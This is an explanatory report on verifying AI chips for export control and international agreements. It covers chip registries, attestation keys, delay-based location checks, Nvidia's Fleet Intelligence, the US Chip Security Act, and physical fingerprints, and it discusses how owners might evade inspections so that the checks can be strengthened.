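A serial number is useful only if the inspector has a record to compare it with. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* described a chip's location and owner as impossible to know after export. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a simple remedy in which inspectors catalogue the identifiers they find at a data centre and match them to its declared inventory. A registry tracks each chip throughout its life, so the inspector doesn't have to rely on the owner's list alone.

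Shavit's version, a "chip owner directory", starts at the fabrication plants. In 2023, he counted fewer than two dozen that could make efficient AI chips. Monitoring their production lines would show how many chips exist. The wafers then go to a larger number of plants for cutting and packaging, so he wants secure and verifiable transport at each step. If anything goes missing, the most recent holder is responsible. Once a chip reaches its final owner, the directory links its identifier to that owner, and someone has to update the entry whenever the chip is resold or damaged. Shavit expects a consortium of governments would have to run the system, since no single inspecting party can monitor an international supply chain.

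*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar registry that would track chips from fabrication to destruction. Belfield thinks it could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would later check random entries against the hardware.

The table follows one chip through a registry of this kind. The proposals focus on production and ownership, so the entries for assembly and repair are inferences about what a full record would need.

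| Step | Who records what | False entry that could free the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The plant records each wafer and the number of dies on it | A good die listed as scrap |
| Packaging | The packaging plant records the dies it receives and gives each working one a package number | A working die listed as having failed its test |
| Assembly | Board and server makers record which die is on which board and which boards are in which server | A server listed as containing a processor that was never installed |
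| Sale | The seller reports the chip's number, the buyer and the delivery site | A front company listed as the end user |
| Transfer | Sender and recipient each report the new owner or site and the date | A move to a site where the chip never arrives |
| Repair | The technician records the unit removed, its replacement and where the removed unit went | A working unit listed as faulty |
| Destruction | The disposal facility records the number it read and confirms the destruction | A replica destroyed under a working chip's number |

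Sales and transfers are harder to falsify than some other entries because a registry can require both parties to report them. If the sender reports 100 chips and the recipient reports 90, the discrepancy is visible at once. Baker considers treaty rules that would allow data-centre chips only in production facilities, data centres, storage, elimination facilities or time-limited transit. A chip that stays in transit past its deadline would then be a reason to investigate.

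Scrap and repair entries may depend on one company's word, so they need an outside check. At a packaging plant, for example, the number of dies received should equal the number packaged plus the number scrapped, and an auditor can ask to see the scrapped dies.

Double reporting also fails if both parties collude. If the insiders and the customer in the US case worked together, as prosecutors allege, they could also have reported the same false end user to a registry, and their entries would have matched.

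Aarne and Petrie favour a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which would need a registry even with its secure processor and protective enclosure. Inspectors cannot pick a chip at random without knowing who owns it, and governments cannot penalise a violation without knowing who controlled the chip. Some chips would also lack the guarantees, and an owner might stockpile those. Aarne and Petrie would therefore register ordinary AI chips as well, along with data centres, fabrication plants and chipmaking equipment. They think the system could do without a registry only if every device were perfectly tamper-proof and could block all violations, and nobody were worried about chips outside the system.

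A registry can expose more substitutions if it records each chip's location as well as its owner. Shavit's directory links a chip to an owner, so an owner could move chips between its own data centres without contradicting the entry. The registry described by Scher and Thiergart includes each chip's location, so a chip at the wrong site would contradict its entry even if the owner were correct.

### Chips that fail

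A chip recorded as destroyed no longer appears on any list of units an inspector might ask to see, so if it still works, the owner has an unlisted spare.

An owner needs few false entries to cheat an inspection. At the annual replacement rate of 0.45% mentioned earlier, an owner with 10,000 chips would replace about 135 over three years. Twenty false failures would raise that total to 155, which an inspector might not find suspicious because failure rates differ between sites and chip models. In the earlier example, 20 spares were almost always enough to defeat the sample of 50.

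Shavit proposes an investigation in the rare case where many of one owner's chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition. A suspicious warehouse fire would trigger it, but an owner who falsely reported a few failed chips at a time would not. Aarne and Petrie recommend verified disposal, which covers both cases, and the trusted facility, not the owner, could mark each chip as destroyed.

The facility still has to establish which chip it has received. An owner could send a replica, or a broken chip from outside the registry, marked with a working chip's number. A mistake here is harder to correct than one at an ordinary inspection because nobody can re-examine a shredded part. The facility should therefore inspect the part before destroying it and keep photographs, measurements or a sample. Dead chips are especially hard to identify because they may be unable to report their electronic number,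 and an owner could damage a chip before sending it to avoid that check.

### What duplicate and retired numbers reveal

Suppose a registry places chip 417 at a data centre in Malaysia, and an inspector reads that number on a chip in Thailand. If the registry records no transfer, the owner may have moved the chip without reporting it, or someone may have copied its number. To find out which, the registry operator can ask for an immediate check in Malaysia. If a chip there also has that number, at least one of the two numbers is false, but inspectors can't tell which from the numbers alone.

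This works because the location declared in the registry conflicts with the inspector's reading. Without declared locations, inspectors would have to read the duplicated number at both sites, which is unlikely if they take small samples. If they read a random 10% of the numbers at each site, any one duplicated number has a 1% chance of being read at both. Even with 50 duplicated numbers, the chance of catching at least one is about 40%. Two readings on the same day are much stronger evidence than two readings a month apart, because an owner could legitimately move a chip between visits.

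In another case, a disposal facility reports chip 417 destroyed in March, and an inspector reads its number in a working server in June. One reading is enough to raise an alarm, provided the registry keeps retired numbers. A clerk may have entered the wrong number in March, or the facility may have destroyed something else. Either way, the inspector has a specific chip to hold and a specific disposal record to check. But if the owner presents the chip under the number of another declared chip, a search for retired numbers will not find it.

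Suppose the owner has tampered with chip 417 and keeps it running in an undeclared room. When the inspector asks for 417, the owner presents a spare with that number copied onto it. The inspector's reading is consistent with the site and status listed in the registry, and there is no second reading of 417 because nobody has inspected the undeclared room. Searching the registry more often would not help, because it doesn't record that the real 417 is in that room.

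As with the dummy servers in the US case, a registry could expose a copied number only if the original chip came to an official's attention, perhaps through a customs seizure or a warranty claim. A number is more likely to be read a second time if people other than the owner often read and report chip numbers. Avellar and Grunewald see cross-checking such reports as one of the main benefits of a central registry. But an owner can avoid most of these readings by never sending the hidden chip for service.

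### Processors exchanged inside a correctly labelled server

A registry that lists only servers can miss a swap that involves no forged serial number. Suppose server S left the factory with eight processors, D1 to D8, and the owner replaces D5 with an untampered processor, D9. The server's label is genuine, it still has eight processors, and it works, so nothing the inspector finds contradicts the registry.

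The missing information is a *parent-child record*, which lists the parts inside each larger unit. It would show which die is on which board, which boards are in server S, and which rack the server is in. An inspector who read the eight processors' electronic numbers would find D9 where the record lists D5, and would then have to ask where D5 went.

In a legitimate repair, the technician would record that D9 replaced D5, and the registry would then list D5 as stored, returned to the manufacturer or awaiting destruction. The registry of spares should also show one fewer chip, because D9 would have come from it. If any of these entries is unmatched, the exchange needs explaining.

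Owners already keep parts of such a record. Avellar and Grunewald propose that owners provide a rack map and an inventory list with serial numbers before an inspection, and that inspectors review rack-level inventories or equipment databases on site. A rack map shows where each server is, but someone still has to record which processors are inside.

The record also has to be up to date. At the replacement rate of 0.45%, a year of unreported repairs would give a random sample of 50 processors about a 20% chance of including at least one innocent mismatch. Inspectors who saw such mismatches regularly might start accepting "unrecorded repair" as an explanation, and an owner could then use it to excuse a deliberate swap. Requiring owners to report each replacement within days would make that excuse less plausible.

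A parent-child record reveals D9 only if D9 reports its own number. If the owner has made D9 report D5's number, the record will match. The record therefore makes substitution harder, because the owner must falsify the processor's number as well as keep the server's label, but the check is no more reliable than that number.

### What US rules required in 2026

The US had no general registry of this kind in 2026. Exporters file shipment details electronically before goods leave, and BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officials can access these filings. But Avellar and Grunewald explain that the quantities and end users in licence applications and export filings describe cumulative shipments, not what is currently at a site. General record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs either.

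An inspector can't determine how many chips to expect from a total of past shipments alone. Suppose filings show that a company received 1,000 chips in one year and 500 in the next. If an inspector later finds 1,300, the other 200 could have failed, moved to another site or gone to a smuggler. The inspector also can't search a shipment total for duplicated serial numbers.

The rules are stricter for Data Center Validated End Users, which are data centres that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has vetted and approved to receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each export. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created this category. Applicants must give BIS the information that its *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists about the prospective end user.

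Once approved, data centres must report to BIS twice a year. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the reports include a "record of current inventory of eligible items received", the dates the items arrived and who received them. Companies that re-export chips to these data centres also report twice a year, giving the quantity and value of the items and any intermediate recipients. An inspector can compare the two sets of reports.

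These reports come closer to a registry, but they cover only approved data centres and may be up to six months old when an inspector uses them. To help detect substitution, they would also need to identify individual processors, because a count alone would not reveal a duplicated serial number or a swapped board.

The approval scheme was still in force in late summer 2026. CustomsMobile's republished copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, checked on 26 August, contains guidelines for Data Center Validated End Users, including standards for physical, cyber and personnel security. In September, Avellar and Grunewald still described a central BIS registry, and wider inventory requirements for other chip owners, as measures the agency could introduce. The Chip Security Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March, would require location checks on exported AI chips,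 which differ from a registry of individual parts.

### Cost, confidentiality and resale

A registry should be cheap to run compared with the hardware it covers. Aarne and Petrie expect management costs to be low enough for governments to include relatively modest data-centre chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that an ownership and location registry could be ready in less than a year, assuming political will comparable to that behind the US response to the 11 September attacks. Ansari is slightly more cautious and rates registries as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

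Checking the entries is likely to cost more than storing them, since someone has to visit warehouses, repair centres and disposal facilities. BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald want accredited private auditors to share the work. Ansari also mentions a proposal to record chip serial numbers on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is difficult to alter. This would make a chip's history harder to rewrite, but it would preserve false entries as securely as true ones.

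Owners have reasons to resist detailed reporting. A complete registry would reveal how much computing power each company or government has and where it keeps it, and parent-child records could reveal how it builds its systems. US export filings are already confidential for commercial and national-security reasons. Governments might prefer to share only totals, and Belfield suggests that allied states begin by exchanging limited, aggregated information about data centres. But totals would not reveal duplicate serial numbers. As a compromise, a central operator could hold the individual records and give inspectors only those for the site they are visiting, though rival states would have to agree on an operator they both trusted.

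Resale makes it harder to keep the registry complete. Chips may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, then to one of a few large distributors, and then to one of many more resellers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, current US law generally does not hold Nvidia and the server makers liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew the reseller intended to divert them. A registry that also covered re-exports would need cooperation from foreign companies and governments, and some might refuse.

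Making the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip gives sellers a good reason to report sales promptly, because they remain responsible until they do. The rule is less effective at the end of the chain, where the last holder may be a shell company that has closed. There may then be nobody left to punish, and the registry will show only where the chip disappeared.

### Chips sold before the registry existed

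A new registry would also start out missing many existing chips. In 2023, Shavit estimated that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his system requires, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. By late 2024, Scher and Thiergart put the number of AI-relevant chips in the millions and knew of no central effort to track them.

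Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' sales records and any existing government registries. They expect high coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of the chips and must already keep records for export control. Some chips could then be returned and fitted with new safeguards. But Aarne and Petrie accept that a census could not rule out secret government data centres, and that governments might pressure companies into falsifying their records.

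Customs data could help show where there are gaps in a chip census. Ansari describes research that uses trade statistics to identify countries through which chips are being diverted. These methods track the flow of goods between countries, so they might show that a census has missed a large shipment, but not which chips were in it.

The risk from chips missing from the registry depends partly on how their owner would use them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers developers who spread a training run over several sites to avoid detection. This is less efficient than using one large cluster, so it needs more chips and is hard to hide if the registry covers most chips. However, newer methods can combine different kinds of hardware, and a developer could add old, unregistered chips to registered ones to push a training run over a regulatory limit without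 the regulator knowing.

An unregistered chip could stand in for a declared chip of the same model, but a much older model should fail even a basic inspection. The supply of usable unregistered spares should therefore shrink as owners replace their hardware with models whose chips were all registered at the factory. Until then, an inspector might detect a spare by checking whether the number in its silicon is missing from the registry, but only if the inspector can be sure that the number came from the chip itself.

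## Can a key built into the chip prove which chip is answering?

A secret key inside a chip can prove that a device holding that key answered the inspector, which is stronger evidence than a serial number. But a valid answer does not prove that the chip in front of the inspector produced it, or that the key exists only in the chip it was made for.

### How attestation works

Attestation uses a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The chip signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can use it to check the signature but not to produce one. The private key never has to leave the chip.

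At the factory, the maker either writes a secret into the die or has the die generate one, and the chip derives its private key from that secret. The maker then issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to one of its chips. The registry should record the public key next to the chip's serial number, because a certificate alone shows only that the chip is genuine, which would also be true of a spare.

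An inspection then has five steps:

1. The inspector sends the chip a *nonce*, a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip measures its firmware by computing a *hash*, a short number that changes if the firmware changes.
3. The chip signs the nonce and the measurements with its private key and returns them with its certificate.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the public key, and confirms that the maker issued the certificate and has not revoked it.
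5. The inspector compares the measurements with approved values and looks up the public key in the registry.

The nonce stops the owner from recording a good reply one month and playing it back the next.

Nvidia's data-centre processors already support most of this. A user of the company's developer forum outlines the sequence for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The inspector's software sends a nonce to the driver, the program a server uses to control its GPU. The driver requests signed measurements from the GPU System Processor, a small processor within the GPU. The inspector's software then checks the GPU's certificate, the signature and the measurements, which cover the driver and the firmware that the GPU loads at start-up.

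Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results of such checks. They include whether the status of the certificate behind the approved driver measurements is good, revoked or unknown, and whether the status report is fresh. Without the freshness check, an owner could replay a report from before a revocation. Intel runs its own verification service and supports attestation for the H100 and the newer B200.

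An inspector needs to know which component holds the key. Avellar and Grunewald describe a unique key embedded in each AI chip, and in the Hopper outline the signed measurements come from inside the GPU. But Nvidia allows the hardware behind attestation to be inside or outside the device. In its switch trays, which connect GPUs, Nvidia keeps the private key in a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component usually separate from the chips it serves. A reply from the tray therefore identifies its TPM, and if a technician moved the TPM to another tray, the identity would move with it.

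### What a valid reply proves

Attestation makes it harder to pass off the untouched ninth chip from the earlier example as the tampered chip 5. The ninth chip has its own key, which the registry lists under another number or not at all, so a copied sticker is no longer enough. A replica without working electronics cannot reply.

A valid reply made with chip 5's key proves that some device used the key after the inspector sent the nonce. That device could be the real chip 5 in another room, or a different chip if someone has copied the key. Even a reply from the right die does not prove that the other dies in the package are original.

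Firmware measurements can reveal altered firmware, but an owner might alter the hardware and leave the measured firmware unchanged. The inspector still has to examine the chip physically and know that it is the same chip that replied.

### Replies from somewhere else

Suppose the ninth chip is on the inspection table, connected to one of the owner's servers. The server could pass the inspector's nonce over the network to the real chip 5, which would return a valid signature. The inspector would then examine the ninth chip and find no physical tampering. The signature check and the physical examination would both be accurate, but for different chips.

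The most direct defence is for the inspector to control everything connected to the chip by plugging it into their own test machine, removing every other cable and blocking radio signals. Any reply would then have to come from inside this isolated setup. This is inconvenient because many data-centre processors fit only particular boards and need powerful cooling. Inspectors might have to bring a compatible server or send the chip to a laboratory that has one.

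Standard commands would make it easier to build a machine that tests a chip's key. Nvidia (2025) documents how its networking devices use SPDM, an industry protocol with separate commands for requesting a certificate, issuing a challenge and collecting measurements. An inspector who sends these commands from their own equipment doesn't have to rely on the owner's software to report the answers.

Timing is a weaker defence inside a building. A signal travels through fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so sending a question to a room 30 metres away and getting the answer back adds only about 0.3 microseconds. Computing a signature takes far longer, and if that time varies by even a microsecond, the inspector can't tell that the question was sent elsewhere.

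A technique called distance bounding tries to solve this with a rapid exchange of single bits. The chip prepares its answers in advance, so it needs almost no time to compute them during the exchange. Distance bounding requires special circuitry, so inspectors can't expect to add it to existing AI chips through a software update. For chips already in use, isolating the chip during the test is more realistic.

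### Copied keys

Isolation does not help if the owner has put chip 5's key into another device. Remote location checks face the same threat, because a chip with a copied key could answer from the wrong place. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* and conclude that such checks need private keys that owners cannot read.

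Research gives inspectors little reason to assume that today's chips would keep their keys secret from a determined owner. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think it will probably remain possible to circumvent checks built into chips until research and infrastructure advance substantially. They call for openly reviewed designs for secure start-up and tamper-proofing, which chipmakers would then have to adopt, and warn that states might need to replace insecure chips. Their standard is demanding because they have in mind states determined to hide violations, whereas a smuggler may have far fewer resources.

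A built-in key protects against substitution if nobody can extract it without ruining the chip. An owner who substitutes a chip wants to keep using or selling the original, so an extraction method that ruins the original would not help them.

Damage short of that helps the inspector less than it might seem. Shavit noted that most physical attacks leave traces, but here the traces would be on the real chip 5, which the copied key helps the owner hide, so the inspector would have to find evidence on the substitute. If makers fix each chip's own key in its silicon, an owner would have to alter the spare before it could answer as chip 5. An inspector who isolates the spare, gets its reply and then examines it has a chance of finding the alteration.

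A chip's keys can also leak before the chip reaches its owner. The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, describes a safeguard in a security design called Caliptra. The chip derives one of its identity keys from a secret that the manufacturer provides and a secret random value that someone can add when the chip arrives. Anyone who copied only the manufacturer's secret during production or shipping could not reproduce this key.

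The Open Compute Project intends this safeguard to protect an honest operator from a dishonest supplier. In a chip inspection, the operator is the suspect, so an inspector or neutral party would need to add the random value. The safeguard also doesn't protect against someone who later extracts both secrets.

Once a maker learns that someone has copied a key, it can revoke that key's certificate. Inspectors would then reject replies signed with the key and ask to see the chip. But as with a copied serial number, the copy may go unnoticed if the owner keeps the original chip hidden.

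If a flaw exposed the keys of an entire product line, the maker would have to revoke the certificates of every affected chip, including those of honest owners. Inspectors would then need another way to identify the chips until the maker could issue new keys, if the chips' design allowed that.

Finally, the inspector depends on the organisation that issues certificates. In the switch-tray design, Nvidia has separate certifying entities for its manufacturing facilities. Anyone who can misuse one of them might obtain a valid certificate for an unauthorised key. This is especially concerning between rival governments, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into chips. A registry that permanently records each chip's public key at manufacture would help, because a newly certified key would conflict with the original entry.

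### Parts exchanged around the key

A key in one die identifies only that die, and the package may contain several others. Nvidia's B200, for example, joins two GPU dies with stacks of memory. Inspectors should worry first about someone swapping a whole processor on a board, because that is an ordinary repair. Replacing a die inside a finished package requires specialised equipment and would probably leave marks.

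Inspectors can check each processor by requesting a separate reply from it instead of accepting one reply from the server. In the earlier example of server S, the replacement processor D9 could match the registry's list of parts by reporting D5's number. But if the list also contained the eight processors' public keys, D9 could not produce D5's signature without D5's private key. Intel's verification service already supports attestation for several GPUs at once, though the inspector would still need to confirm that all eight replies came from inside server S.

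Designers could give each die in a package its own key and have the dies check one another. They could also derive a single key from secrets in several dies, so that replacing any one of them would change the key. A combined key like this suits a package that nobody expects to repair, but it would be awkward for a board, because every legitimate repair would change the key and require a new certificate.

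A chip can also derive its key from a *physically unclonable function*, a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing variation. The chip can regenerate the key when needed, so the key doesn't have to stay in memory while the chip is off. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* leaves open how secure such identifiers are and how much they would reduce usability and chip performance. The function also has to include the parts the inspector wants to verify, because variation in one die cannot identify a neighbouring die.

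### Challenging every chip at once

Testing every declared chip at once prevents borrowing, because the owner has no time to move chips between tests. It can also expose copied keys if the test keeps each chip fully occupied.

In the earlier case, an owner declares 100 chips at each of two data centres but has only 150 in total. If the owner has copied the keys of the 50 missing chips, the 150 chips could quickly return 200 valid replies, because signing a nonce takes so little time. To prevent this, the inspector could send each declared chip a different task that takes one chip 60 seconds, and require a signed result within 66 seconds.

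If the owner could divide the tasks freely, 150 chips would need 80 seconds to do the work of 200 and would miss the deadline. But 182 chips would finish in just under 66 seconds, so the owner could hide up to 18 missing chips within the time allowed for normal variation. A task that is hard to divide works better, such as one that fills a chip's memory and needs frequent access to all of it. A chip doing two such tasks would take about 120 seconds, so even one missing chip would cause a late result.

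An inspector needs to check both the keys and the work. Checking only the keys shows how many keys are available but not how many chips, while the owner could do the work on undeclared chips if the keys weren't checked. The inspector also needs tasks whose results are easy to check, or a trusted machine on which to repeat a random selection of the tasks.

This test would not expose chip 5, the tampered chip in a hidden room. It has its own key and can do the work, so all eight declared chips would answer on time. The inspector would know that eight suitable devices were available, but would still need to examine chip 5 under isolation. An owner with both a copied key and a spare chip would also pass, because there would be enough hardware for every key.

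The test would take little computing time, about 1,667 chip-hours for a one-minute test of 100,000 chips. Interrupting a large training run could use more than that, since the operator may have to save its progress and restart. Chips that are off or awaiting repair can't answer, so inspectors would have to examine them by hand. If 1% of a 10,000-chip facility were unavailable, they would have 100 chips to examine.

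No one appears to have published a demonstration of simultaneous, timed challenges across a whole data centre. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests research into tasks that only a large number of chips in one place could finish in time and, separately, into having chips attest to one another. O'Gara and colleagues propose occasional random authentication challenges to monitor which chips are connected, but expect these to be less secure than encrypting the traffic between chips.

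### Estimating location from delay

Timing is more useful for working out which country a chip is in. In a delay-based location check, a trusted *landmark server* at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet and measures how long the signed reply takes. Several landmarks can each estimate the chip's distance this way, and the overlap between their ranges gives its approximate location.

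A signal in fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 1 millisecond means the chip is at most about 100 km away. If the owner had a link through air or space, where signals travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be about 150 km. Any time the chip spends computing reduces these distances.

Timing a chip's replies locates it precisely enough for many export rules. If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 km by fibre, or 750 km by the fastest possible link. Either distance rules out mainland China. But round-trip times to two rooms 100 metres apart differ by only one microsecond, so an inspector cannot use the same check to determine which room chip 5 is in.

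Ordinary internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, and congestion slows it further. O'Gara and colleagues describe methods that allow for this. Some use a fixed ratio of delay to distance, and others use formulas fitted to network conditions. These methods can narrow the estimate, but they are easier to fool than an estimate based on the physical limit. If a formula assumes a slow, indirect route, an owner with a fast private connection can make a chip seem closer to the landmark than it is.

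An owner can also slow the reply, though this only makes the location less certain. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location if they cannot rule that out. That rule would discourage deliberate delays, but it would also cast suspicion on honest owners with poor connections. The landmarks need protection too, since someone who controls one can falsify its measurements. Using many landmarks helps, and researchers have designed methods that still work when a certain proportion are compromised.

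Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks as highly effective and much less invasive than visits. Citing an earlier report by Brass and Aarne, they put firmware development at under $1 million and a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If the network covered a million chips, even the upper figure would be only $12.50 per chip a year, though that would not include the cost of investigating suspicious results.

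Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but rudimentary prototype of the method on the H100, and say Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a version that measures delays to its own servers. Scaling up is less certain. O'Gara and colleagues ask what changes would be needed to cover millions of chips, and how to include data centres that stay offline for security.

The method cannot locate a chip in a box. A regulator could partly address this by setting a deadline for each chip's first reply. For the servers allegedly sent to China in April and May 2025, a 90-day limit from shipment would have expired by mid-August, around the time of the first staged audit. Missing replies would have given auditors a reason to insist on powering on some of the servers, though they would not have proved that the servers were gone. The deadline would need exceptions for construction delays, and those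 exceptions would also need checking.

### Nvidia's tracking software

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI hardware ("neoclouds") to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia presented the requirement as a way to combat smuggling and diversion. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia intends to use it to verify the identity and location of hardware during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

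Fleet Intelligence relies on a program that the customer installs on each server. Nvidia says it displays an inventory of GPUs, detects faults and checks integrity. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but provides attestation only for the last two.

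For Hopper chips, an inspector using Fleet Intelligence would therefore have to rely on data from software on the owner's server. This limitation seems to be in the tool rather than the chip, because Intel's service can attest an H100. Many H100s are already abroad, so the tool would be more useful against substitution if it attested them too.

The location check is also hard to assess. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has given neither a timetable nor the exact method of verifying location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the check is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That would usually identify the country, but perhaps not near a border such as the one between Singapore and Malaysia.

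TechRadar reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but has not disclosed its enforcement procedures or the penalties for refusing. These inspections would provide a second source of evidence, but the manufacturer would still be checking its own customers.

### The Chip Security Act

US law may soon require some form of monitoring. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes the Super Micro indictment, which came a week earlier, as the decisive trigger.

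The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

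By early December 2026, the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said negotiators had made only minimal changes to the chip measures.

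The Act would direct the Department of Commerce to require a way of tracking the location or monitoring the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, but not necessarily delay-based checks. According to ZDNet Korea, the committee's version does not make location-tracking technology compulsory and lets Commerce waive some rules if they would harm US competitiveness. The same version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one acceptable mechanism and gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement.

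Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so owners could move incriminating equipment before auditors arrive. If Commerce accepted scheduled audits without attestation, owners would also have time to swap in replicas.

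## Can physical fingerprints tell one chip from another?

In small tests, physical fingerprints have distinguished chips of the same model, including 24 of Nvidia's H200 AI processors. A fingerprint could therefore expose a spare that carries the right serial number. The tests don't show how often the method would err with thousands of chips after years of use, or whether an owner could fool it.

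### Enrolment and matching

In *enrolment*, the manufacturer or an inspector measures a random feature of each chip, ideally before the chip leaves the factory, and stores the reading under the chip's serial number. At an inspection, the inspector measures the feature again. The two readings never agree exactly, because temperature, wear and the measuring equipment add noise. The inspector therefore calculates a *distance*, a measure of how much the readings differ, and accepts the chip if the distance is below a *threshold*.

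According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), a paper on recognising processors by their physical behaviour, the feature used must vary enough between devices to single one out and must stay stable over time and under changing conditions.

If an owner could replace chip 5's stored reading with one taken from a spare, the spare would pass as chip 5. The registry operator should therefore hold the readings, and the owner should not be able to alter them.

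Chips already on the market were not enrolled at the factory, but inspectors could enrol them at a first visit. Later matches would then show that the owner was presenting the same chip as before. But if the owner had already replaced a chip with a spare, the inspector would enrol the spare under the original chip's number.

### Choosing a threshold

A *false acceptance* occurs when the inspector accepts a different chip as the enrolled one, and a *false rejection* occurs when the inspector rejects the enrolled chip. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

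A test at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, shows the trade-off. In *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (2014), Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues used a handheld camera to recognise tags containing thousands of randomly placed reflective particles. They scored each reading by the percentage of image features that matched, which measures similarity rather than distance, and set the passing score "arbitrarily" at 5%. In 24 repeat readings of two tags, between 7.9% and 35.6% of the features matched, so every reading passed. Images of different tags had almost no matching features.

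With a passing score of 10%, three of the 24 genuine readings would have failed. With a score of 0.5%, the software would have started accepting patterns that did not belong together, because photographs of one tag lit from different directions, which show different sets of particles, matched at 0.5% and 0.7%. Any score between 1% and 7% would have avoided both errors, but a test of two tags can't show whether that gap would remain with thousands.

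The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false rejection makes more work for the inspector and casts unfair suspicion on the owner, while a false acceptance lets a substitute through. Each additional spare gives the owner another chance of a false acceptance. If each spare has a 0.1% chance of passing as chip 5, the chance that at least one of 20 would pass is about 2%. An owner who could see chip 5's enrolled reading might find out which spare would pass, so enrolled readings should be secret as well as unalterable.

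Checking a chip's claimed identity is easier than searching the whole registry. If unrelated chips match one time in a million, comparing a chip with the record for its claimed identity will rarely produce a false match, but searching a million records for an unlabelled chip will produce about one false match on average.

### What each fingerprint identifies

A fingerprint identifies only the part that carries it, and an inspector may need to power up or dismantle the equipment to read it.

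| Fingerprint | Part it identifies | Could someone separate it from the part? | Does the chip need power? | Does the chip need removing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical variation | The die, or several dies if the test involves them all | Not without altering the silicon, though software could report a false reading | Yes | Not for the reading itself |
| Image of the surface | The outside of the package or board | Yes, if someone can copy or resurface it | No | Often, or at least its heat sink |
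| Image of the interior | The package and its internal connections | Probably not without opening the package | No | Usually, to fit in a scanner |
| Random tag | The package, board or enclosure the tag is attached to | Only by detaching the tag intact, which a good adhesive prevents | No | Not if the reader can reach the tag |

### Electrical variation in the die

Physically unclonable functions can serve as fingerprints as well as sources of keys. One common kind uses ordinary memory cells, which each settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Tiny manufacturing imbalances make many of the cells settle the same way every time.

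Researchers have also looked for usable variation in processors already on sale. A GPU contains many small processing units that share a fast memory called a cache. In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) timed how long each of the 142 active units in a data-centre GPU took to fetch data from the cache. The times ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on the unit and the data's location in the cache.

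Alpay and Başaran repeated the test on a second L40. The averages were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but different units were fast and slow on each GPU, and a classifier told the two apart every time. They think the difference most plausibly comes from manufacturing variation combined with which two of the chip's 144 units are disabled. There are only 10,296 ways to choose two units from 144, so if the choice of disabled units explained most of the difference, many L40s would share a fingerprint. Alpay and Başaran acknowledge that two GPUs are too few to characterise a whole population.

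The average time for each unit barely changed during an hour at full load, but finer details did. A model trained on readings from an idle L40 correctly identified which unit had produced a reading only 8.5% of the time under load, but 91.4% of the time after calibration under load. Inspectors should therefore measure chips under the same conditions as at enrolment, or enrol them under several conditions.

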